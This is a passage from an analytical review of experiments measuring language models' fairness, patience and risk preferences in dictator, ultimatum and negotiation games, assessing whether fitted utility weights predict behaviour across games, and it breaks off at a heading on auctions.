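The dictator's formula does not contain α, so gifts of half or less are almost no help in predicting rejections. A dictator who gives half might accept a single dollar as a responder or refuse 49. GPT-4o's gift of 50 dollars puts its β above 0.5, and its 1-dollar threshold puts its α at about 0.01 or lower. One utility function fits both results, but only because each result sets a separate weight, so neither could have been used to predict the other.

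The formula also has trouble with a gift of 30 percent, since it predicts half or nothing. One way out is noise. A dictator with a β close to 0.5 is nearly indifferent between all gifts up to half, so its gifts may average 30 percent, but they will be scattered. A model that gives 30 dollars every time needs a curved utility function instead, such as one that penalises the square of the gap:

$$U(p) = 1 - p - c(1 - 2p)^2$$

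The best gift is then 1/2 − 1/(8c), which is 30 percent when c is 0.625. A player who gives nothing in 40 percent of games and half in the other 60 percent also averages 30 percent, so the average alone isn't enough to tell the two players apart.

### Weights fitted to dictator games

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook and colleagues studied ten models with public weights. In their version of the dictator game, the model offers the other player a share of a sum, which the other player can accept or reject. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps the whole sum, so a self-interested model should offer nothing.

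They described the game in three ways. One prompt asked the model to advise a "Player A", another told the model that it was Player A, and a third asked what it would offer "me", the user. The table shows the average offers implied by their regressions when the model did not have to give a reason, along with the fitted weights.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user | Weight on being ahead (β) | Weight on being behind (α) |
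|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
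| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% | 2.02 | 1.86 |

Cook and colleagues reverse the usual labels for the weights, using α for being ahead and β for being behind, and report the weights as natural logarithms. Their α of 1.303 for OLMo 2 is therefore a weight of 3.68 on being ahead, and a negative value means a weight below 1, not a liking for inequality. The table above uses the usual labels and gives the weights themselves rather than their logarithms.

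The weights and the noise level were estimated together, using the logit choice rule. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so its offers had no variation to fit.

Cook and colleagues conclude that every fitted model except Llama 4 Maverick is much more averse to inequality than people are. For people, they quote weights of 0.42 on being ahead and 0.49 on being behind, by their own labels. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, averaged 289 human estimates and found somewhat different weights of 0.33 and 0.47. Most of the models' weights are several times larger than either pair.

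The size of the models' weights means little, though, because the offers can't determine it. With noise σ, the inverse of precision, the logarithm of an offer's probability rises at one rate up to half and falls at another rate beyond it:

$$\frac{2\beta - 1}{\sigma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + 2\alpha}{\sigma}$$

The offers determine these two rates, but the fit has three unknowns, so many combinations fit equally well. For Phi 4, weights of 1.48 on being ahead and 1.82 on being behind produce exactly the same probabilities as weights of 0.80 and 0.21 with less than a third of the noise.

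The offers support only part of the conclusion. If a model's offers become more common as they approach half, its β must be above 0.5 whatever the noise level, which is higher than the human average. The offers don't show that models mind being behind more than people do.

Taken literally, the large weights also imply strange behavior. A player with a β of 2 would throw away some of its own money to reduce its lead over the other player, and as a responder it would refuse any offer above two thirds of the sum. Cook and colleagues didn't test the models as responders.

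The models may also have misunderstood which game they were playing. When Phi 4 explained an offer of 40 percent, it noted that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That is a reason to be generous in an ultimatum game, but here a rejection would have left Phi 4 with everything. To test whether the models understood the rules, Cook and colleagues used a third game, in which the other player chooses which share to take. Even a selfish player should divide the money evenly in that game, and the models roughly did. But a model that always divides money evenly would pass this test without understanding the rules, so the test is convincing only for Gemma 3, which offered half in this game and nothing in the other.

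### The same game in other words

Llama 4 Scout and both Mistral Small models recommended offering almost nothing when they advised Player A, but offered about half when they played as Player A. No single pair of weights can fit both results, since β would have to be below 0.5 for the advice and above 0.5 for the play.

However, the advising prompt also reminded the model that Player A wanted as many points as possible, and the playing prompts did not. A model that maximises points on request is following an instruction, so its choices reveal little about how it would share money otherwise. The reminder can't explain the difference between the two playing prompts, under which Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44 percent to "Player B" but only 16 percent to the user.

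Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs match those of the dictator game, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. In another version, the user has leftover yen to sell to an acquaintance, and Phi 4 Reasoning suggested a discount of about 16 percent, roughly half what it had advised Player A to offer. Changing the acquaintance to a best friend made no detectable difference for any of the five models tested.

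Cook and colleagues think that masking works partly because the models no longer recognise a famous experiment. They may be right, but masking also changes who benefits. A person could consistently share money equally with a stranger and see no reason to give a bank a discount. Whatever the cause, the masked games show that a weight fitted to "Player B" doesn't apply to every counterparty, which is a problem for prediction.

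Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional American identities, with details such as age, occupation and home town, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The identity had surprisingly little effect on six of the models, accounting for less than 6 percent of the variation in each one's offers, but it accounted for 65 percent in Gemma 3's. An accountant persona led Mistral Small 3.1 to justify a near-equal split in an accountant's language. Abels and colleagues found large effects when they used personas that stated what the model should care about instead of describing who someone is.

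Changing the models' internal activations worked better. Cook and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the model "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable", and recorded the difference in activations as a "control vector". Adding or subtracting this vector moved offers towards nothing or towards half. Although they computed it from the currency-trading version, it also shifted offers in the ordinary dictator game. The models therefore share some internal feature across the two wordings, even though their offers often differ.

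The fitted preferences were less stable in their other experiment, which measured patience. Each day, the model could accept a wage permanently or keep collecting unemployment benefit and wait for a better offer. A consistent player has a lowest acceptable wage, which researchers can use to calculate how much it discounts the future. Gemma 3 had a clear cut-off almost every time, while Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted nearly every offer.

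Even the models with clear cut-offs did not have a stable discount factor. For a given model and prompt wording, its standard deviation was typically 0.2 to 0.3 as the wages and benefits changed. For Mistral Small 3.1, the discount factor was about 0.18 when the prompt described the sale of a financial asset and 0.64 when it described a job search. Both prompts told the model to maximise its total income, so a low discount factor may reflect bad arithmetic more than impatience.

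Smaller changes in wording can matter too. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a dictator game in ten neutral wordings, ten times each, and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). Most models usually gave half, compared with a human average of about 28 percent. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half under every condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, and it kept much less for itself when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

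System prompts that companies had written for their own chatbots also changed how much models gave. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, but Claude's had no significant effect. If a company measures a model's generosity under a bare prompt and then deploys it with several pages of instructions, the model may therefore give a different amount, even if the instructions never mention money.

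### From giver to receiver

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a model that gives generously as a dictator and accepts small offers as a responder. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B also gave more than people did and accepted smaller offers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted smaller offers than people did too, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. Personas affected the smallest offer a responder would accept more than any other choice. They changed it significantly in 52 percent of the combinations of model and persona, compared with 13 percent for contributions to a public good.

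Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) reported a similar pattern in an earlier generation of models in *LLM economicus?*. They had models play both roles in ultimatum games over 2 to 10 dollars and analysed the six that could work out both players' payoffs, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. These models generally put more weight on being ahead and less weight on being behind than people do.

The low weight on being behind comes from offers that the models accepted, which is the right kind of evidence. The high weight on being ahead is much less secure. Ross and colleagues took their formula from Blanco and colleagues, who used it for the modified dictator game. In that formula, β is 1 minus the equal payoff, as a share of the total, at which a person stops keeping everything. Ross and colleagues replaced that payoff with the average ultimatum offer, which is a poor measure of guilt because it partly reflects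 fear of rejection. The substitution also makes β fall as offers become more generous. A proposer who offers nothing gets a β of 1, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62 percent on average, gets 0.38, less than the 0.54 for GPT-4, which offered 46 percent.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) uses much the same approach and reports weights of 0.542 on being ahead and 0.454 on being behind for Gemma-7B. The weight on being behind, α, also has a problem here. Gemma accepted practically any positive offer, but offers were whole numbers from pots as small as 2, so no positive offer could be below 1. If a responder's lowest acceptable offer is 1, its estimated α is 0.5 in a pot of 4 and 0.125 in a pot of 10. A responder who cares only about money can therefore look moderately envious.

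I still trust the basic finding that many models accept low offers, because GPT-4o could choose any amount from 0 to 100 dollars and chose 1. I am less sure that these models are indifferent to unfairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the model watches one player divide money with another and can pay to punish the divider. GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. Punishment rose sharply when the split moved from 15/15 to 16/14. The divider wasn't treating the model itself unfairly, so the weight the model puts on getting less than another player would not have predicted the punishment.

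### From dictator to proposer

Comparing dictator gifts with ultimatum offers tests a model's consistency without estimating its utility weights. Suppose a model's utility as dictator is highest when it gives 30 dollars. Every smaller gift then has lower utility, even though the recipient has to accept. In the ultimatum game, a smaller offer also risks rejection. The model should therefore offer at least 30 dollars, provided that it gives larger offers at least as high a probability of acceptance as smaller ones, and that its utility is higher for the 30-dollar split than for both players getting nothing. This holds for any utility function over the two payoffs, including a purely selfish one.

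Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models' offers in the two games, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and about 1,500 answers per model in each game. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators.

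DeepSeek-R1 played much as a selfish player would. It gave almost nothing as a dictator and offered 4 percent on average in the ultimatum game, where its written reasoning was about how little it could offer without provoking a rejection. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent in the same game. The human players in the experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied had offered 19 percent, which is unusually low because the instructions were designed to encourage low offers.

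Polachek and colleagues conclude that half of the models fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the offers. Both prompts included the hint that the smallest possible offer would earn the model the most money. The ultimatum prompt gave a longer explanation, including why a responder who wants money should accept any offer. A model that follows these hints would lower its ultimatum offers more than its dictator gifts. Both prompts also asked for an answer "as if you are human", so the offers may reflect the model's predictions of what people do.

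When Polachek and colleagues repeated the request to answer like a human at the end of the ultimatum prompt, offers rose in seven of the ten models, even though the repetition added no information about the game. Offers fell in nine of the models when the prompt said that the proposer already had 493 rupees. If the models counted this money as part of their lead over the responder, inequality aversion should have raised their offers.

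The comparison tests only the direction of the change. The Fehr-Schmidt function also predicts the size of the offer. A proposer with a β above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game, whatever it believes about the responder. GPT-4o's gifts in Wang and colleagues' experiments imply a β above 0.5, but its ultimatum offers in Polachek and colleagues' experiments averaged 34 percent. The two prompts were very different, so the error can't be attributed to the change of game alone, but it shows how far off a forecast can be when the game and the prompt both change.

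### Human and AI opponents

The Fehr-Schmidt function has no term for who the other player is, and the shares it predicts do not depend on the size of the sum. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied both the other player and the sum. Six models played ultimatum games over $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, either for themselves or as advisers to a human, and against either a human or another AI. The table gives each model's averages over all these conditions and the α implied by its average threshold.

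| Model | Share offered | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Models that offered more also tended to demand more. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77, which hints at some rank validity across roles. With six models, though, it would need to be about 0.89 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The link may also reflect beliefs more than fairness, since a model that would refuse 30 percent may expect others to refuse it too.

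The averages hide large differences between conditions. According to the fitted regressions, the DeepSeek model playing for itself offered a human about half of any sum, but it offered another AI 54 percent of $10 and only 6 percent of $10,000. Llama 3.3 gave another AI nearly everything when it played for itself, yet it advised a human to offer an AI 7 percent or less. The advising prompt did not tell the model to maximise anything, unlike the one Cook and colleagues used, so advising can change a model's offers even without that instruction.

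Noise can't explain this, because most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time within a condition. A single pair of weights can't explain it either. The DeepSeek model would need separate weights for humans and AIs, and its weight for AIs would have to shrink as the sum grew while its weight for humans stayed the same. Llama 3.3 would need another pair of weights for advising.

Such a function may be a fair description. When Araujo and Uhlig let the size of the sum and the identities of both players interact, their regressions explained 84 to 94 percent of the variation in offers for four of the models, but only 29 percent for GPT-5 mini and 14 percent for Mistral. However, every new term needs data from the condition it describes. A term for the opponent's identity would be justified if weights estimated from offers to humans and AIs at 10 dollars also predicted the offers at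 10,000, or the thresholds for accepting offers from each. Araujo and Uhlig did not hold out any conditions to check this, and for the DeepSeek model, weights estimated at 10 dollars would not predict the offers at 10,000.

Offers above half are a more basic problem, because no positive α and β can produce them. An equal offer already satisfies every responder in the model, and offering more costs the proposer money and leaves it with less than the responder. The language models' written reasons often describe rejection as the main risk. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping 1 dollar and offering 9 to make sure an AI would accept. A proposer that expects lower offers to be rejected could make such an offer even if it were entirely selfish.

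Einwiller and colleagues found that Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away more than half as dictators, when nobody could refuse, so fear of rejection can't fully explain the offers in the ultimatum game. Some models seem to put more weight on the other player's money than on their own, or to follow a rule about being generous. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the cause is training that rewards helpfulness, but neither experiment compared a model before and after such training, which would be needed to test that idea.

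Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the attainable payoff the proposers gave up. They assumed that a human accepts 25 percent or more and that an AI's threshold is the one the model reported for that situation. A proposer who offers a human half gives up a third of the attainable payoff, keeping 50 dollars out of a possible 75. Llama 3.3 gave up 96 percent when it played for itself against another AI, because it offered nearly everything. Gemma 3 gave up 100 percent when it advised one human playing another, because its offers were below 25 percent and so counted as rejected.

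These are opposite mistakes, though the low offer may not always be one. Some people accept 20 percent, and a proposer who knew that might reasonably take the risk. The figures support the conclusion that these models don't reliably maximise the proposer's earnings, but not that they are too kind, since offering too little produces the same loss.

### Which forecasts to trust

A fitted weight is most useful for predicting play in a slightly reworded version of the same game, and only for models as steady as DeepSeek-V3 or Claude 3 Haiku. Even for those models, a rule that always predicts an equal split would do just as well. For a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Small 3.1, I would want to observe its offers with the actual prompt and counterparty before relying on any estimate.

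A model's gifts in the dictator game don't predict which offers it will refuse as the responder in the ultimatum game, because gifts of half or less carry no information about α, the weight on getting less than the other player. Better data on gifts would not fix this, so refusals have to be measured directly. A preference fitted to one game may also fail to predict even the direction in which a model's play changes in another, and weights fitted to people are often a poor guide to what the same people do in a different game. Most of these comparisons used models that are now a generation or more old, so the figures for any particular model are less likely to last than the theoretical limit on what gifts reveal.

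## Negotiation over several rounds

In an ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a bad offer leaves both players with nothing. When negotiation runs over several rounds, a player can ask for a better offer instead, so refusing costs less and both sides have a reason to hold out.

In a typical setting from *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a buyer and a seller haggle over a house with an asking price of 240,000 dollars. The buyer will pay at most 235,000 dollars and the seller will take no less than 225,000. Any price between these limits, called reservation prices, leaves both sides better off than no deal. Neither side knows the other's limit, and each gains by misrepresenting its own. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a 1983 theorem that no bargaining rules can both make honesty worthwhile and secure every beneficial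 trade. The side that minds waiting less can also hold out for more. Language models usually negotiate in free text, and a message can reveal a limit or mislead the other side about it.

Most experiments use induced values, meaning that the prompt states the reservation price or payoff formula, so mismeasured utility can't explain a failed prediction. The model may instead have wrong beliefs, plan badly, make arithmetic errors, or act partly on its own preferences rather than the assigned ones. For example, a model told to sell for as much as possible might still dislike a lopsided deal. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of models with people and found the models fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium in bargaining and several other kinds of game. This is only weak evidence that models act on their own preferences, because fair play and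 equilibrium play are often very different.

### The alternating-offers benchmark

Suppose two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no last round. A dollar received one round later is worth δ₁ dollars now to the first player and δ₂ to the second. Let x be the share the first player gets when it proposes, and y the share the second player gets when it proposes. If the second player refuses, it can propose next round and get y, which is worth δ₂y now. The first player therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps the rest. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed:

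$$x = 1 - \delta_2 y, \qquad y = 1 - \delta_1 x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. The second player accepts the other 47 percent immediately, because waiting a round for 53 percent would be worth the same to it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published this result in 1982. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes it as the game's unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. Subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

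The formula is very sensitive to patience. If the second player's discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the first player's share rises from 53 to 71 percent. The discount factors that Cook and colleagues fitted to models' choices varied far too much to be useful here.

In this benchmark, risk aversion has no effect if each refusal shrinks the money by a tenth, because nobody faces a gamble, but it does affect the outcome if each refusal instead carries a 10 percent chance that the talks collapse. In that case, a responder whose utility is the square root of its share accepts an offer of s if √s is at least 0.9√y, where y is the share it would get in the next round, so s must be at least 0.81y. The responder therefore bargains as if its discount factor were 0.81, and a first player who is indifferent to risk gets 70 percent.

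### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, added private information. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which creates an expected profit of about 2,160 dollars to divide. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units, and the expected profit is about 960 dollars. A high-demand buyer may therefore want to pretend to be a low-demand one to pay less.

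Both sides received the payoff formulas and both discount factors in their prompts, along with an instruction to refuse any contract that would lose them money. In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The conditions differed in the buyer's demand, who proposed first, and the two sides' patience.

Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes the best available moves given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other player's moves. In this equilibrium, the two sides agree immediately if the buyer proposes first. If the seller proposes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two.

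| Measure | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible profit, before the cost of delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible profit, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is much more patient | 70.9% | about 91% |
| Buyer's share when the seller is much more patient | 40.2% | about 13% |

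The models nearly always found a good contract, but they took too long. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player that agrees in round three instead of round one loses 19 percent of its profit, and with a factor of 0.4 it loses 84 percent. When sellers opened, they proposed 60.5 units on average, which was close to the average of the two demand levels and wrong for both kinds of buyer. Before discounting for delay, the companies' best models captured 98.9 percent of the possible profit, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest tier. But the best models took longer to agree, and after discounting, both tiers captured about 65 percent.

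Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, because a round between language models takes seconds and may cost a real company nothing. The lost profit is therefore weak evidence of commercial losses. But the assigned utility still failed to predict the models' play, because it included the cost of delay and the models acted as if that cost mattered less than it did.

Moving from a much more patient seller to a much more patient buyer raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, which is the right direction but well short of the rise of about 78 points that the benchmark predicts. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that four factors explain, but together those factors explain only 15 percent of the total variation. The company that made the model is not one of the four.

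Results differed greatly depending on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. Every model was assigned the same payoffs, so the payoffs can't explain these differences. The companies also ranked in the same order when the models could exchange only numbers.

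A preference for equality could explain why the average divisions were less extreme than the benchmark, but not the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When two copies of this model negotiated, the buyer took 91 percent. A model that disliked unequal outcomes would avoid that result in either role. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to make passive counteroffers based on its costs, which looks more like a habit specific to selling than a preference about who gets the money. For the other models, a preference for equality and a weak grasp of discounting both remain plausible explanations. An experiment could separate them by telling a model that its opponent will accept any profitable offer and checking whether it still offers an even split.

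In a much simpler kind of failure, the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the best models. In most of these cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Even a perfectly known utility function won't predict whether a model rejects a contract if the model can't work out that it would lose money.

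Giving an agent its owner's true preferences was not always best for the owner either. When the owner's real discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt gave them a lower, less patient one, even though in theory a more patient player gets a better deal. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gains are probably overstated. Their tests still show that the setting affected the owner's earnings.

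### What moves the price

Shah and colleagues had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate the house sale with itself 100 times, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. The median price was $230,000 for people, exactly halfway between the seller's and buyer's limits. It was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, a price at which the seller gains nothing and the buyer gets the whole $10,000 between the limits. The median was about $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

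Shah and colleagues report that the buyers opened at the seller's floor of $225,000, and that sellers using three of the models often disclosed their reservation price early, against their instructions. A low opening is good for a buyer, and the odd behaviour is the seller's willingness to settle at the floor. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the buyers' opening as a failure to assert value.

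The opening figures are also doubtful. Shah and colleagues define the "anchor" both as a side's first offer and as the centre of a curve fitted to all its offers. Human buyers had an anchor of $230,500 and human sellers $229,500. If these were first offers, buyers would typically have started by offering more than sellers were asking, so the anchor is probably the centre of each side's offers. The final prices don't depend on how the anchor is defined, and they are enough to show that the sellers bargained badly.

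Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides a better or worse alternative to a deal, and more or less time pressure. With a description of the house and recent sales nearby, GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $232,500 whether the seller was in a strong position or a weak one. Without this information, it settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. The information affected the settlement price more than bargaining power did, even though it changed neither side's reservation price.

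*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tests assigned utilities more directly. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the price of a car and nine other terms, such as the warranty, colour and delivery date. Each side's utility was a weighted sum of the terms, with weights drawn at random for every negotiation. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price either side proposed, but only weakly related to how much weight either side's utility gave to price.

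Part of this may be harmless, because price made up only 17 percent of the buyer's utility. Such a buyer can reasonably pay more for a better warranty. But the sellers were not making such trades. The final price differed by no more than about 1,000 dollars depending on whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred model or interior.

Knowing the buyer's preferences did not appear to help the seller. Cosentino and colleagues gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, and the seller's written reasoning generally described them correctly. But sellers mostly used the list to accommodate the buyer. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, the buyer's average utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, though the seller's loss could be due to chance.

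Small models can ignore the values they are assigned. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a negotiation in which a small model was assigned 5 points for each hat or ball and nothing for books. When its opponent resisted, the model accepted a single book.

### Closing a deal and profiting from it

A high agreement rate can hide poor bargaining, since the easiest way to reach agreement is to give in. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that measures agreement rate and bargaining quality separately. Each model negotiates a price with a scripted opponent whose reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden. A language model words the opponent's messages, but the script alone determines its offers. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them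 no price was acceptable to both sides.

In negotiations where a deal was possible, a model's score is the share it captured of the gap between the two reservation prices, or zero if there was no deal. Its average score therefore equals its agreement rate multiplied by its average share in completed deals. The table shows five of the models and a simple rule that, with each offer, moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its reservation price.

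| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Share when it agreed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| 30 percent rule | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |

Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but earned much less from them. Both had the same kind of assigned payoff and faced the same opponents, so the payoff alone could not have predicted how much either would earn.

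Because Zhang and colleagues know exactly how the opponent works, they can calculate nearly optimal play and see where a model falls short. They first give the model the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, and then the traits themselves. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 percent of the shortfall remained even when it was given the traits, so its main problem was acting on the information it had. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct probabilities removed only 1 percent of the shortfall and the traits removed the rest, so its difficulty was deciding what to do under uncertainty.

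In the same experiment, some of the scripted opponents sent free-text messages whose tone reflected their stance, and others kept their tone uninformative. A good negotiator should do at least as well with the extra information, but all 13 models captured 1 to 6 percentage points less with it. For nine of them, the loss was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and hostile ones made their play brittle. A utility function that depends only on the price cannot represent either effect.

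Models had stable bargaining styles. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with ones based on Amazon products, eleven models' scores under the new prices had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their scores under the original ones. Results from one set of negotiations can therefore predict which models will do better in another, at least when the opponents follow the same script.

### Treating each model as a strategy

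Another approach does not use the model's utility function. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had models negotiate over how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They treated each model as a single strategy that maps a description of the situation to a way of negotiating. They then had the models play one another, recorded the average payoffs, and analysed the resulting table as a "meta-game" in which each player's only move is to choose which model negotiates for it.

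Suppose two tough models earn 20 points each because their talks often collapse, two soft models earn 50 each, and a tough model facing a soft one earns 70 to the soft one's 30. If everyone sends the soft model, anyone can gain 20 points by switching to the tough one. This possible gain is called regret, and it is zero in equilibrium. In this example's equilibrium, two thirds of people send the tough model, and both models average about 37 points. Everyone would be better off if all sent the soft model, but nobody gains by switching alone.

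Smithline and colleagues tested nine versions of language models alongside simpler negotiators. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models of the time showed weaknesses against a rigidly tough strategy.

The researchers still need to know what the items are worth to the people the models represent, but they don't have to assume anything about what a model wants, believes or plans. Its habits and mistakes are already part of the measured payoffs. The method also captures the opponent's effect on results, which is large in Liang and Xu's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 54 percent as a buyer against itself but 67 percent against the other companies' best models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models, found that more capable models extract more from weaker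 ones. That is a useful general rule, but Liang and Xu found that it can fail when the models come from different companies. Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable models they tested, kept only 27 percent as a seller against its rivals.

But a payoff table applies only to the models, prompts and games that produced it. Nine models make 45 pairings, counting each model against itself, and a tenth adds ten more. If the stakes change or one side becomes less patient, the researcher may have to run all the pairings again. A valid utility function could predict the effect of such a change without new negotiations, and it could help explain why a model concedes. The payoff table is the safer guide for a company choosing between existing agents for a familiar kind of deal.

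### Measuring preferences before the negotiation

No published study appears to have elicited a model's own fairness or risk preferences and used them to predict how it negotiates. Buchanan and Foster measured the risk attitudes of twelve models but did not have them bargain, while the negotiation experiments assign payoffs without measuring the models' own preferences.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B cautious, neutral or bold personas and had each choose among nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The copies first made 120 choices alone, then 60 in pairs, and each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices.

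The choices copies made alone predicted their choices in pairs quite well. Alone, the cautious copies chose location 3.1 on average and the bold ones 7.2. When Okada and colleagues paired cautious copies with bold ones, the average choice was 5.7, about half a step above the midpoint of the two solo averages. Choices in the other kinds of pair were even closer to what the solo choices predicted. Cautious copies moved further towards their partners than bold ones did, whereas among people the bold partner moved further.

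This supports the idea that risk preferences can carry over from decisions made alone to joint ones, but the test was easy. The personas made the preferences unusually strong and distinct, and without personas the copies' fitted risk preferences varied only about half as much as people's. The pairs also made no offers, couldn't refuse a deal, and shared the rewards equally, so they had no split to negotiate.

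Preferences about fairness also pose a problem of scale. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a negotiator that adds the other side's utility, multiplied by a weight, to its own. Suppose an item is worth 3 points to the negotiator and 5 to the other side. With a weight of 0.2, giving it away adds only 1 point, which doesn't make up for the 3 lost. With a weight of 2, it adds 10, and the negotiator gives away almost everything. A questionnaire might correctly identify a model as generous and still give a useless forecast if the weight used in the forecast doesn't fit the point values in the negotiation.

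Risk attitudes would be easier to test, because the alternating-offers benchmark predicts when they should matter. Researchers could measure these attitudes with investment choices, as Buchanan and Foster did, and then have the same models bargain with full information under two sets of rules. If the measurements carry over to bargaining, the more cautious models should get smaller shares when each refusal might end the talks, but not when a refusal only reduces the amount to be divided.

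## Auctions

The bargaining experiments often leave it unclear whether a model settled for less because of its preferences or because it bargained badly. Auctions make these explanations easier to tell apart. The experimenter states what the item is worth to each bidder and can test the same bidder under two payment rules, only one of which should make its bid depend on its attitude to risk.

### Where risk aversion matters

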